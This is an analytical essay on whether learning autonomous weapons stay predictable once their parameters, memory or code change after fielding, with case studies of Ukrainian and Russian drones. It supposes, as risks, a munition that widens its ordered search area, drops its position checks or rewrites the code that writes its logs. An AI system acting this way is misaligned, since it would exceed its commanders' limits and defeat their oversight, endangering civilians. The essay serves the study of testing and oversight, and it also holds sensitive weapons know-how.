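# Self-modification and behavioural stability in autonomous weapons: can a learning military agent stay predictable?

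## What can change in a learning weapon after it is fielded?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One of the oldest is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. This small unmanned aircraft carries a warhead and circles over an area until its sensors detect an air-defence unit's radar, then dives into it. Its maker, IAI (2025), sells it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Harpy follows rules that engineers wrote before it flew. With machine learning, a weapon could instead alter its own parameters, code, memory or mission settings after it enters service. Such lasting changes are called self-modification. They raise the question of behavioural stability, which is whether the weapon's behaviour stays within stated bounds of what people tested.

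*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how a mission runs. Before launch, people set the area, the loitering time and the category of target. The munition flies to the area by GPS coordinates or along a programmed route, then switches on its seeker, a receiver that picks up radar signals and locates their source. If several radars are transmitting, the munition may rank them by rules its programmers supplied. If it cannot find the preferred target, it moves on to a secondary one. A later version, Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours. Most loitering weapons do not return, and they destroy themselves if they find no target.

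The definition of an autonomous weapon follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition sent to find any radar vehicle of a certain type within a set area is therefore autonomous. The distinction is blurry in practice. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the term has no settled meaning, and policy matters as much as engineering. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which could fly a whole mission alone but reportedly waits for an operator to approve each attack.

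Even when such a weapon does not learn, its user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, because sensor inputs and a generalised target profile trigger the strike (International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC, 2026). Yet *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes Harpy among older weapons that behave predictably, because their tracking functions are simple. Both descriptions are correct, since the crew that launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will strike but can know the fixed rule it uses to choose. If the weapon learns after fielding, that rule may change.

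### From written rules to a trained model

Suppose a newer munition does the same job, using a trained model to interpret what its sensors pick up. It carries the sensors described in *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI's brochure for a smaller relative of Harpy: a radar receiver combined with daylight and infrared cameras, for use against vehicles whether or not they are transmitting. Its crew sends it to attack one air-defence radar vehicle within two hours, inside a square 20 kilometres on a side. These limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks are its mission parameters.

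The model is a very long formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it, often millions of them. Before training, these numbers are more or less random, and so are the model's answers. In supervised learning, engineers feed in recorded signals and images labelled with the right answer ("air-defence radar", "weather radar", "lorry"). They measure how far the model's answer is from the right one, then shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, errors on this material become rare. In reinforcement learning, the machine isn't given the right answer but receives a score, called a reward, that rises as the outcome gets closer to the desired one. This suits problems such as deciding where to search next, because an engineer can score a simulated flight more easily than write down the correct turn for every second of it.

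Training of either kind can produce a policy, which is a rule that leads from observations to actions. In symbols:

action = π(o, m, c; θ)

Here π is the policy, o is the current sensor reading, m is what the munition has stored from earlier, c is the set of mission parameters, and θ (theta) is the set of parameters learned in training. Engineers can see the formula's inputs and outputs but, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, they have difficulty following the steps in between. This makes it hard for them to predict the response to an input very unlike the training data. Much of what people know about such a model comes from testing it, and each test is evidence about the model with the values θ had at the time.

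### Frozen, retrained, or still learning

The Pentagon directive counts a weapon as fielded once the military puts it into operational use or makes it available for such use, even if it is a prototype. Discussions of "adaptive" weapons often conflate three situations that differ in what happens to θ after fielding.

In a frozen model θ no longer changes, but the behaviour still varies from second to second because o and m do. The munition turns to follow the radar vehicle when it drives off, and switches to its camera when the radar stops transmitting. A weapon described as one that "adapts in real time" often does no more than this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "adaptivity" for shifts in behaviour in response to new inputs, which a frozen model shows constantly. To distinguish reaction from learning, an engineer can clear the short-term memory at the end of the flight and feed in the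 recording of the first ten minutes again. A frozen model will give the same outputs as before, apart from any randomness its designers built in, while a model that has learned in the meantime may give different ones.

A frozen model can still fail badly if its surroundings change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Its parameters are the same as when it passed its tests. Writers use "drift" for any decline in performance over time, so the word doesn't show whether the machine itself has changed.

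Between missions, people can retrain a system by collecting recordings from recent flights, running the training again and fielding the result as a new version. Online learning happens while the system is operating, and no person approves each change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats the two together because both can change a system after deployment and both call for monitoring, repeated testing and configuration control, meaning a strict record of which version is where. That grouping is reasonable, but retraining lets people test and reject a new version before it flies, which online learning does not allow unless its designers add such a step. Boulanin and Verbruggen warned that unless engineers freeze the learning algorithm at the end of training, a deployed system might learn something nobody intended. They were writing when machine learning in weapons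 was still experimental. Trained models have since been used on the battlefield, though they do not necessarily keep learning there.

Most loitering munitions fly only once, so whatever one learns in its two-hour flight is destroyed when the warhead detonates, along with the evidence that it learned anything. The learning outlasts the flight only if the munition can return to base, as some larger types may, or if it sends its update to others over a data link. If each munition in a batch of a hundred learns from its own flights, the army ends up with a hundred different versions of the weapon.

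### What can change, in order of reach

Any term in the formula except o can change in a lasting way, and so can the procedure that changes them. The changes below are ordered by how much of the weapon's later behaviour they could affect, from a little to all of it. They are not ranked by danger, since a small shift in perception can lead the weapon to kill the wrong people, while a large shift in tactics may harm nobody.

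Short-term memory (m) comes at the bottom. Suppose the munition detects a radar at the edge of a wood and stores its position. The radar shuts down, and ten minutes later the munition flies back to search that spot with its camera. Without the stored position, it would have searched elsewhere. This would surprise nobody, because testers saw the same behaviour in trials and the memory lasts only until the flight ends.

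A memory that lasts can change how a machine behaves on later missions, even if its model parameters stay fixed. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system for robots in defence and other hazardous work. It was tested on five kinds of machine, including a four-legged robot and a quadrotor drone, but not on a weapon. The system's main models are frozen when the robot leaves the laboratory. In the field, when the robot succeeds at a task slightly outside its training, it stores the episode in permanent memory as a new skill, with no label from an operator and no change to θ. The system itself judges whether the attempt succeeded. On a stream of varied tasks, this raised the success rate from 74.0% to 87.9%. An engineer who checked only the main models' parameters would wrongly conclude that the robot's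 behaviour had not changed. A reusable munition of the same design might search woods first on every later mission because it once found a target in a wood. To detect that change, someone would have to compare the contents of its memory before and after.

The parameters that handle perception can also change. In an invented example, the munition scores every signal from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an air-defence radar, and it dives only above 0.90. A civilian weather radar scored 0.84 in trials. The enemy then alters its radar's pulse pattern to look more like a weather radar's, and the model updates itself to keep recognising the enemy radar. The weather radar now scores 0.93. The munition's routes, height and threshold haven't changed, so an operator watching it on a map sees nothing unusual until it dives. An engineer could catch the change beforehand by running old recordings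 through the updated model, but only with access to the model and enough time.

Perception can also change while every model involved stays frozen. In the robot experiment in *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (2026), small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) went in and out of service during the run. One optical classifier started work at episode 119. By episode 167 its performance had dropped, and the system suspended it. It later returned to service with its original parameters. On the 144 test cases that new classifiers covered, accuracy was 84.72%, compared with 48.61% for the colour-based method that the robot otherwise fell back on. But a tester who had examined the robot at episode 100 would have examined a different set of classifiers from the one in service at episode 119.

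Tactics are the part of the policy that selects actions, such as the search pattern, the height and how long to wait before a dive. A munition whose tactics had changed might wait for a second transmission instead of attacking at the first, or come in low along a road where it used to dive from above. The low approach would change the risk to people on the road even if the target were the same. An operator with a live link would see an unfamiliar track on the map, and the enemy's radar crews might see it too. Perception and tactics cannot always be separated, however. As Singh and colleagues point out, many current robot models combine perception, reasoning and action in one network, and a single update to such a network can change both what the machine recognises and what it does about it.

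Mission parameters (c) are the limits that the crew set. If the best signals keep coming from two kilometres outside the search square, and the munition widens the square or adds a third hour to its time limit, it has replaced part of its orders. The Department of Defense requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to break it off or go back to the operator. This is probably the easiest change to detect, since the limits are a handful of explicit values and anyone with the log can compare them with the order. The limit on targets is less explicit. "Air-defence radar vehicles only" means, in practice, whatever the perception model scores above 0.90, so the weather radar can become a target if its score rises above that, without any edit to the mission parameters.

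The most far-reaching change is to the system's own code, or to its learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into new parameters or new memories. The munition might take larger steps when it updates θ, or count a radar's silence as proof of a kill when the crew had only switched the radar off. It might drop the routine that checks its position against the square. An engineer who knows the original learning rule can reason about what the weapon might become, but that reasoning may no longer hold once the rule or the code changes. The robot built by Singh and colleagues stops well short of this, because it adds skills under a fixed rule that people wrote, and only within families of skills it already has. Changes of this kind are also the hardest to detect, because the code that changed may be the code that writes the log. A technician could compare the software with a sealed copy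 from the factory, but only if the munition came back.

### Testing, certification and weapons review

A new weapon goes through three kinds of check before it is used, and all of them start from a fixed version. In testing, engineers run the weapon through simulated and live trials across its operating conditions (the environments, targets and enemy actions they expect it to meet) and count how often it strikes what it should and leaves alone what it should not strike. After a change, they run a regression test, repeating the earlier trials to see whether anything that worked has broken.

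Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on that evidence, that a specified version is fit for a specified use. For the munition, it might cover one software release, used against named types of radar in open country. It would not cover the next release, or the same release used over a city.

A weapons review is a state's legal check on whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to make this check when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own directive requires legal reviews for both purchases and modifications. The lawyers would want to know, among other things, how reliably the munition tells an air-defence radar from a civilian one, and their figures would come from the version that the testers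 flew.

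## What would it mean for a changing weapon to stay predictable?

Testers, certifiers and lawyers examine one version of a weapon. If the weapon changes, someone has to decide whether the later version is still close enough to the one they examined. An army might want the weapon to act as it did in the trials, or it might only want a guarantee that the weapon never does certain things. It might also care mainly about results, such as how many radars the weapon destroys and how many bystanders it kills. People use the word "predictable" for all of these. *Mystery Machines*, a press release from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes "significant ambiguity" over the word's meaning, and diplomats still argue about it.

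### Closeness, invariance and stable effects

Let s be a situation the munition might meet, including its orders. Let a₀(s) be what the tested version does in that situation, and aₜ(s) what the munition does after t changes to its parameters, lasting memory or code.

Closeness means that the new version rarely acts differently from the tested one:

Pr[aₜ(s) ≠ a₀(s)] ≤ ε

Pr is the probability over situations drawn from the operating conditions, and ε (epsilon) is a small number that people choose, say 0.1%. Engineers can estimate the left-hand side by running both versions on the same recordings and counting how often they disagree. Every disagreement counts the same, whether the weapon turns left instead of right or dives on the wrong vehicle.

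Invariance means that no version ever takes an action from a forbidden set:

aₜ(s) ∉ F(s), for every s and every t

F(s) contains the actions the weapon must never take in situation s, such as diving outside the search square or after the two hours are up. Because this rule covers every situation, no number of trials can show that the weapon will always obey it. That requires a proof or a device that blocks forbidden actions. Even then, a limit such as "never dive on a civilian radar" is only as reliable as the perception model that identifies the radar.

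Stable effects means that the rate and kind of harm stay within what a commander expects:

Lₖ ≤ hₖ(t) ≤ Uₖ, for every kind of harm k

Here hₖ(t) is how often version t causes harm of kind k per mission, and Lₖ and Uₖ are the lowest and highest rates the commander expects. There is a lower limit because destroyed enemy radars also count as harm, and a munition that never attacked anything would be useless to the army, even though it would be safe for bystanders.

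Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose an update changes what the munition does in one situation out of 10,000. With ε at 0.1%, it easily passes the test for closeness, but invariance fails if the one change is a dive outside the square. The munition that has learned to come in low along roads now acts differently on nearly every flight, so closeness fails. Invariance holds because its orders don't mention height, and whether the effects stay stable depends on who is on the road. A munition might also learn to cut a corner outside the square on most flights. This violates both closeness and invariance, but the effects stay stable if it still destroys as many radars and kills no more bystanders than before.

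Drone swarms are a less artificial case. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* discusses the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of coordinating drones made by the company Halcon. It is hard to foresee how the swarm will use each drone, but that flexibility can help the swarm reach its objective more reliably.

Most people probably care most about stable effects. These are also the hardest to measure before a war, because they depend on who and what is nearby. Engineers tend to use closeness as a stand-in because it is easy to measure in a laboratory, but it is only loosely connected to harm.

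### New errors behind a better average

Suppose the munition's classifier labels 95.0% of 10,000 test images correctly, and a retrained version labels 96.5% correctly. Errors have fallen from 500 to 350. If 120 of those 350 are new, the update has fixed 270 of the old errors and left 230. Accuracy has risen by 1.5 percentage points, but 390 images have gone from right to wrong or the reverse. Nobody could work this out from the two accuracy figures, which would be the same if the update had fixed 150 old errors and added none, or fixed all 500 and added 350.

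Researchers call the 120 images negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as their share of all the images:

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of images the old version got right, which gives 120 / 9,500, or about 1.26%. Neither figure shows where the flips are concentrated. If the test set includes 200 images of civilian weather radars and 100 of the flips fall among them, the new version, though better overall, gets at least half of the weather radars wrong.

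Flips appear even when nobody intends a change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training images and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would change the answer from right to wrong on about 5.2% of all images.

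Engineers can reduce negative flips, the cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, but the only sure way to avoid them all is to keep the old model. In a method that Yan and colleagues call focal distillation, training penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many models cut the rate to 1.70%, but required more than fifteen times as many parameters, which might be too many for a small aircraft's computer.

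Protecting old behaviour can also interfere with the purpose of an update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that when classifiers have to learn new categories, protecting the old ones may keep them from learning the new ones well. A munition retrained to recognise a new enemy radar might stay consistent on the old radars but recognise the new one poorly.

Recent language models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive versions of several models grade whether a passage answers a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had right. Llama 3.1 was far more accurate overall than Llama 3, but it misgraded 6.7% of the cases that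 Llama 3 had right.

It would help if a system could flag its own likely flips. Sheng and Lu tested a range of warning signs on six pairs of model versions and found none that worked everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was low confidence in the new answer. Among questions the old model had right, it ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time on their main test, compared with 50% for guessing. In the field, nobody knows which answers the old model had right, and without that information the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%.

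Another option is to restrict the direction of change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) allows only one change to a model's answers, replacing an answer with no answer, and checks how many correct answers this loses. The equivalent for a weapon would be an update that can call off attacks but never add one. Such a munition might let real targets go, but it could not make a new wrong strike unless it called off one attack and then attacked something else instead.

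### What an update does to the people who use it

People who work with a machine learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with a game. People were paid online to work with an AI assistant named Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective and was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted Marvin's verdict won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The player could instead have the object checked and earn nothing. Always accepting would have earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

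Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as just the small blue squares, and these players' results improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

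Ordinary retraining often produces harmful updates of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict which patients would die in hospital, then trained another on 5,000. The second was clearly better overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had right. That share was between 53% and 76% for five other pairs of models, compared with 98.7% in the 95.0% to 96.5% example. Adding a penalty for new errors could make updates considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but only up to a point, after which accuracy suffered.

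The game was simple, and trained soldiers might relearn faster than people paid a few cents a round. But Marvin's players could accept or reject each verdict. The crew of an autonomous weapon can't, so it has to use what it knows about the weapon's weak spots earlier, when it chooses the area, the time and the type of target. If an update shifted the munition's mistakes from airports to farmland, a crew that had learned to keep it away from airports might still do so and send it over farmland.

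Watching the new version fly would teach the crew little unless the flight showed where it differs from the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid, then judged whether the updated agent was better than the old one. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. They judged significantly better after seeing both versions side by side on the board where the two scores differed most. For the munition, the equivalent would be a flight past the weather radar rather than a routine one. But choosing that flight requires knowing where the versions differ. The researchers could compute the scores on every board, which nobody can do for a battlefield.

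Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system. In his medical example, two hospitals update their copies of a diagnostic system separately, and a doctor who enters identical symptoms at both may get two different diagnoses. Scherer (2016), in *Who’s to Blame (Part 5)*, describes the same difficulty with weapons. A soldier who has learned to use one M777 howitzer can use any other. With a learning weapon, the soldier would need training on the model and "unit familiarity", or knowledge of what that particular machine had learned in earlier fighting. In this respect, retraining all the weapons together and issuing one common version is much easier for users.

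### How a frozen model can surprise its users

If nothing in the weapon changes, closeness is perfect, since aₜ(s) and a₀(s) are the same, but the weapon may still be unpredictable. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, separates technical unpredictability, operational unpredictability and a lack of understanding. A system is technically unpredictable if it may not perform as it did in testing. It is operationally unpredictable if people can't foresee its individual actions because they can't foresee the situations it will meet, even if it works perfectly. People lack understanding of a system if they can't follow how it gets from input to output, though they may still be able to predict the output.

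Harpy is unpredictable only in the operational sense, since its crew knows the rule it follows but not which radar will switch on. A frozen classifier in a controlled trial may be the reverse, because the testers know exactly what it will meet and can forecast its error rate, but cannot explain any individual answer. The campaign group Article 36 argues, however, that people cannot predict a system they do not sufficiently understand. This seems right for untested conditions, where forecasts depend mostly on understanding how the system works.

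A frozen model can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as the forest-trained model can in the desert, but a change in how often it encounters familiar objects can also change a weapon's effects. Suppose a frozen munition mistakes a civilian weather radar for a target 5% of the time. Over 10,000 flights in open country, it encounters such a radar on 100 and wrongly dives at 5. Over the same number of flights near a city, it encounters one on 2,500 and wrongly dives at 125. The harm to civilians is 25 times greater, even though the software is identical to the tested copy.

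That error rate is known, but *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems will also have failures "that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because no data set covers everything they will encounter. Holland Michel told *Popular Science* that even a weapon meant to attack only machines could attack people if the data it collects about a building are incomplete.

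Freezing a weapon guarantees that it stays close to the version people tested, but its effects may drift as the war changes. Retraining might bring the wrong dives near the city back down to 5, but only by making the munition act differently from the tested version. An army that asks for "stable behaviour" has to decide whether it means stable actions or stable effects.

### Are soldiers any more predictable?

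A common objection is that armies already rely on soldiers, who learn in the field, change under stress and sometimes kill the wrong people, and that nobody recertifies them after each battle. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of war, reports the related argument that many human violations of that law come from emotion, irrationality and bias, which automation might reduce. Perfect predictability is also impossible for any weapon. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* points out that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and treats predictability as a matter of degree that could in theory be stated as a probability.

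One reply is that officers know a good deal about how people make mistakes. They expect tired sentries to be jumpy, and they can ask a soldier who behaves oddly what he thinks he saw. His answer may be wrong or dishonest, but it is still evidence. Hatherley notes that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system can't question it like a colleague. Soldiers also have local knowledge that a machine may lack. In a hypothetical case from Scherer, a learning weapon fires on a house and kills ten civilians because similar houses had hidden snipers in an earlier war. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper.

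Another reply is that munitions running the same software can all make the same error at once. Suppose each of a hundred soldiers has a 1% chance of mistaking a certain weather radar for a target, independently of the others. On average one of them gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in ten million. Now suppose a hundred munitions with identical software each have the same 1% chance, but all respond to the signal in the same way. The average is still one error, but 99 times out of 100 none of them errs, and the remaining time all hundred do. Real soldiers aren't independent, since they share briefings and officers, but they aren't copies of one another. Munitions that learned separately would also be less likely to err together, though an army would then learn less about the rest by testing one of them.

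Machines have one large advantage over soldiers, which is that engineers can run a frozen model through a million recorded situations and get the same result when they repeat the test next year. The comparison with soldiers is therefore a good argument against demanding perfection, and a fairly good one for some frozen weapons. It is weaker for a weapon that keeps learning, because each change makes some of the earlier test evidence out of date, and the commander still can't question the weapon as they could a soldier.

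### Commander and enemy

Armies also want their weapons to be unpredictable to the enemy. This conflicts less than it seems to with being predictable to the commander, who needs to know a weapon's limits and likely effects, while the enemy wants to know its next move. Suppose the munition chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to approach from the north or the south, so the enemy has to guard both sides. Its commander can know these odds, and know that it will not leave the square, without knowing which direction it will choose.

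*Algorithmic fog of war* notes that designers may add this kind of randomness to stop enemies from gaming a system through what it senses, and that the randomness makes the system harder to predict. But a weapon can behave randomly without its behaviour changing over time. If the munition was equally likely to come from each direction in the trials and still is, it is as close to its tested version as it could be. If it has learned to come from the north nine times out of ten, it has changed. A fair measure of closeness would therefore compare the odds and ignore single flights.

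Learning can make a munition less predictable to both the enemy and its own commander. An enemy who captures a munition that no longer learns can practise against it until they find a trick that fools it, and the same trick will work on the next one. A munition that has learned since then may no longer fall for the trick, but its commander's knowledge will also be out of date unless someone passes on what has changed. An update does not always make a munition harder to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", where a new model is fooled by deliberately manipulated inputs that the old one resisted.

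Firm limits carry a risk if the enemy learns them. A radar crew that knows the munition never dives outside its square, or never within 200 metres of a hospital, can park where it won't be attacked. That gives an army a reason to keep the limits secret, even from outsiders who want to check that the weapon obeys them.

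## Why would an army want a weapon that learns in the field, and does any army have one?

Armies want weapons that adapt because their enemies adapt. In the Russia-Ukraine war, each side keeps changing its drones and its methods of stopping the other's. According to Breaking Defense, Ukrainian and NATO experts at an electronic-warfare conference estimated that this technology needs an upgrade about every eight weeks. They were thinking more of radio links and jamming than of AI models, but an enemy has just as much reason to fool a model that recognises targets.

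### The case for learning

Suppose the munition is deployed with a model that recognised nearly every enemy radar vehicle in trials. Within a month, the enemy has covered its vehicles with a new kind of netting, parked inflatable copies in nearby fields and changed its radar pulses. None of this was in the training data, so the frozen model misses vehicles under the netting and sends munitions into the inflatables. If the munitions could learn, and had some way of telling which attacks had failed, later attacks might succeed more often.

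DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has made this argument about machine learning in general. In *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), it wrote that programs fixed after training cannot react to unforeseen circumstances in the field. To add anything new, engineers have to take the system offline and retrain it, which DARPA called "a long and arduous process".

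Jamming makes the problem worse. Over a working radio link, a crew can correct a weapon or send it a new model, so the enemy tries to cut the link. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Ukraine developed drones with machine vision partly because others were losing their signal before they reached the target. These drones store an image of the target and stay locked on even if it moves. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes another solution, in which the crew controls the drone through an optical fibre that unspools behind it and is immune to radio jamming. A drone with neither a cable nor a working radio has to use the model it carried at launch, even if that model is out of date, and most attack drones never return to receive a new one.

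An enemy can also exploit anything a weapon does the same way every time. Ukraine uses interceptor drones to bring down Russian ones. According to The Strategist, Russia responded by mass-producing Supercam drones with radio detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and trigger an evasive manoeuvre. Because the manoeuvre is automatic, interceptor pilots who see it often enough may learn to anticipate it. A Supercam that adjusted its manoeuvres based on which had worked before would probably be harder to catch.

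### DARPA's lifelong-learning programme

DARPA announced its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2017, and work began the next year. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines* describes the aim as a system that learns continuously while it carries out its tasks, "without forgetting previous learning". The agency wanted this because defence work is unpredictable and requires quick adaptation. It also wanted the learning to stay within limits "that the system cannot override", according to the announcement reprinted by I-Connect007.

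Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, report results from five research teams, all working in simulators. None built a weapon. One system drove a car and a motorcycle through traffic, another searched houses for objects, and a third fought small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The closest to the munition was a drone that learned to recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment at different times of day.

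The evaluators scored 18 configurations of these systems on five measures. In 13 of them, learning one task gave the system a head start on another. Only three met the threshold for keeping old skills, which was no loss at all, so a system that lost a little skill failed along with one that lost nearly all of it. The driving system's losses were mild. An early version of the house-searching system forgot badly, scoring −60.1, where a score below zero means that old skills got worse. After the team changed its method, the score rose to 4.4.

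Improving one ability often weakened another. The drone team found that a component for consolidating memories helped with new tasks but made the system worse at remembering old ones. The driving team cut the strength of its protection for old skills to a tenth. Retention seemed to improve (its score rose from −2.73 to 0.26), perhaps because the strong setting had preserved skills the system had only half learned. But the system's score for speed of learning fell by about half.

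These experiments show that a machine can keep learning after its initial training, at least in simulation. They also suggest that an army would have trouble getting both quick adaptation and reliable memory. Newer designs may ease this conflict. For example, the robot built by Singh and colleagues kept its main models frozen and stored new skills separately.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters, programmed before launch to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Their operators had no link to them after launch, so nobody could watch the attack or stop it. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24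 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's word is the only evidence for this. The test was a one-off, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

Neither account identifies the computer or the model on the quadcopters, or mentions any learning in flight. The drones may have needed it less than the munition would. A weapon that attacks everything it sees still has to detect things, but it doesn't have to track changes in how enemy radars differ from civilian ones.

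Much more is public about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. It was a Molniya, a small aeroplane-shaped attack drone, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones they examined contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots and sells for a few hundred dollars. An unencrypted module held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

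The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes a drone whose operators sent it to a particular petrol station. It was to choose its own target on the final stretch, and had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented this, because the drone failed at flying round an obstacle.

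Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the attack looks. Some of it has outside support, because reporters from *The New York Times* photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, as Meduza noted in its 2026 summary.

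Both summaries describe a model that people trained before launch, and neither mentions any change to it in flight. The recovered computers might show whether it changed. If two drones from the same batch had flown different routes and still carried identical model files, neither had altered its parameters in flight. Neither summary reports such a comparison.

The unencrypted computer also supports the case for adaptation. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the defenders could read what the drones were built to attack. If a drone can't learn in the field, defenders who know it looks for propane tanks can cover the real ones or put dummies somewhere harmless.

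### Does any weapon learn during a mission?

None of these reports describes a weapon that updates its own targeting model during a mission, though some descriptions of autonomous weapons could give that impression. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, discusses both attacks and writes that machine learning systems can "adapt in real time", but gives no evidence that either kind of drone learned anything in flight. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy speaks of weapons "adapting to their environment without human intervention" in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Both descriptions would fit a frozen model, because it still reacts to every new sensor reading.

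Sometimes the army adapts rather than the weapon. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026) that Ukraine was adapting its technology "almost in real time". She was describing people changing their weapons. A manufacturer could likewise call a drone "self-learning" because its engineers retrain the model on recordings from customers. Kokhanovskyy, as quoted, claimed only that the drones near Bakhmut acted alone, not that they learned.

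Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a confirmed case. In early 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet deployed on the battlefield in Ukraine. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the Bakhmut test had already taken place by then, but the press did not report it for at least another year. In the United States, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

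Learning is also easier to hide than autonomy. Investigators can see that a drone has no antenna, but not whether its parameters have changed. If Russia were using large numbers of learning drones, Ukraine would probably have found signs of it, because it examines the wreckage and publicises what it finds. The public record is much weaker evidence against a small secret test, or against learning in American and Chinese weapons that no enemy has had the chance to take apart.

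### Can people retrain weapons fast enough?

Russia and Ukraine have adapted quickly without any confirmed weapon that learns in the field. Ukraine has trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). Bondar estimates that the resulting systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Ukraine favours small, specialised models, which Bondar calls "easier to train and update" in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies are also writing AI software that works on many kinds of drone. A single update might therefore serve several kinds.

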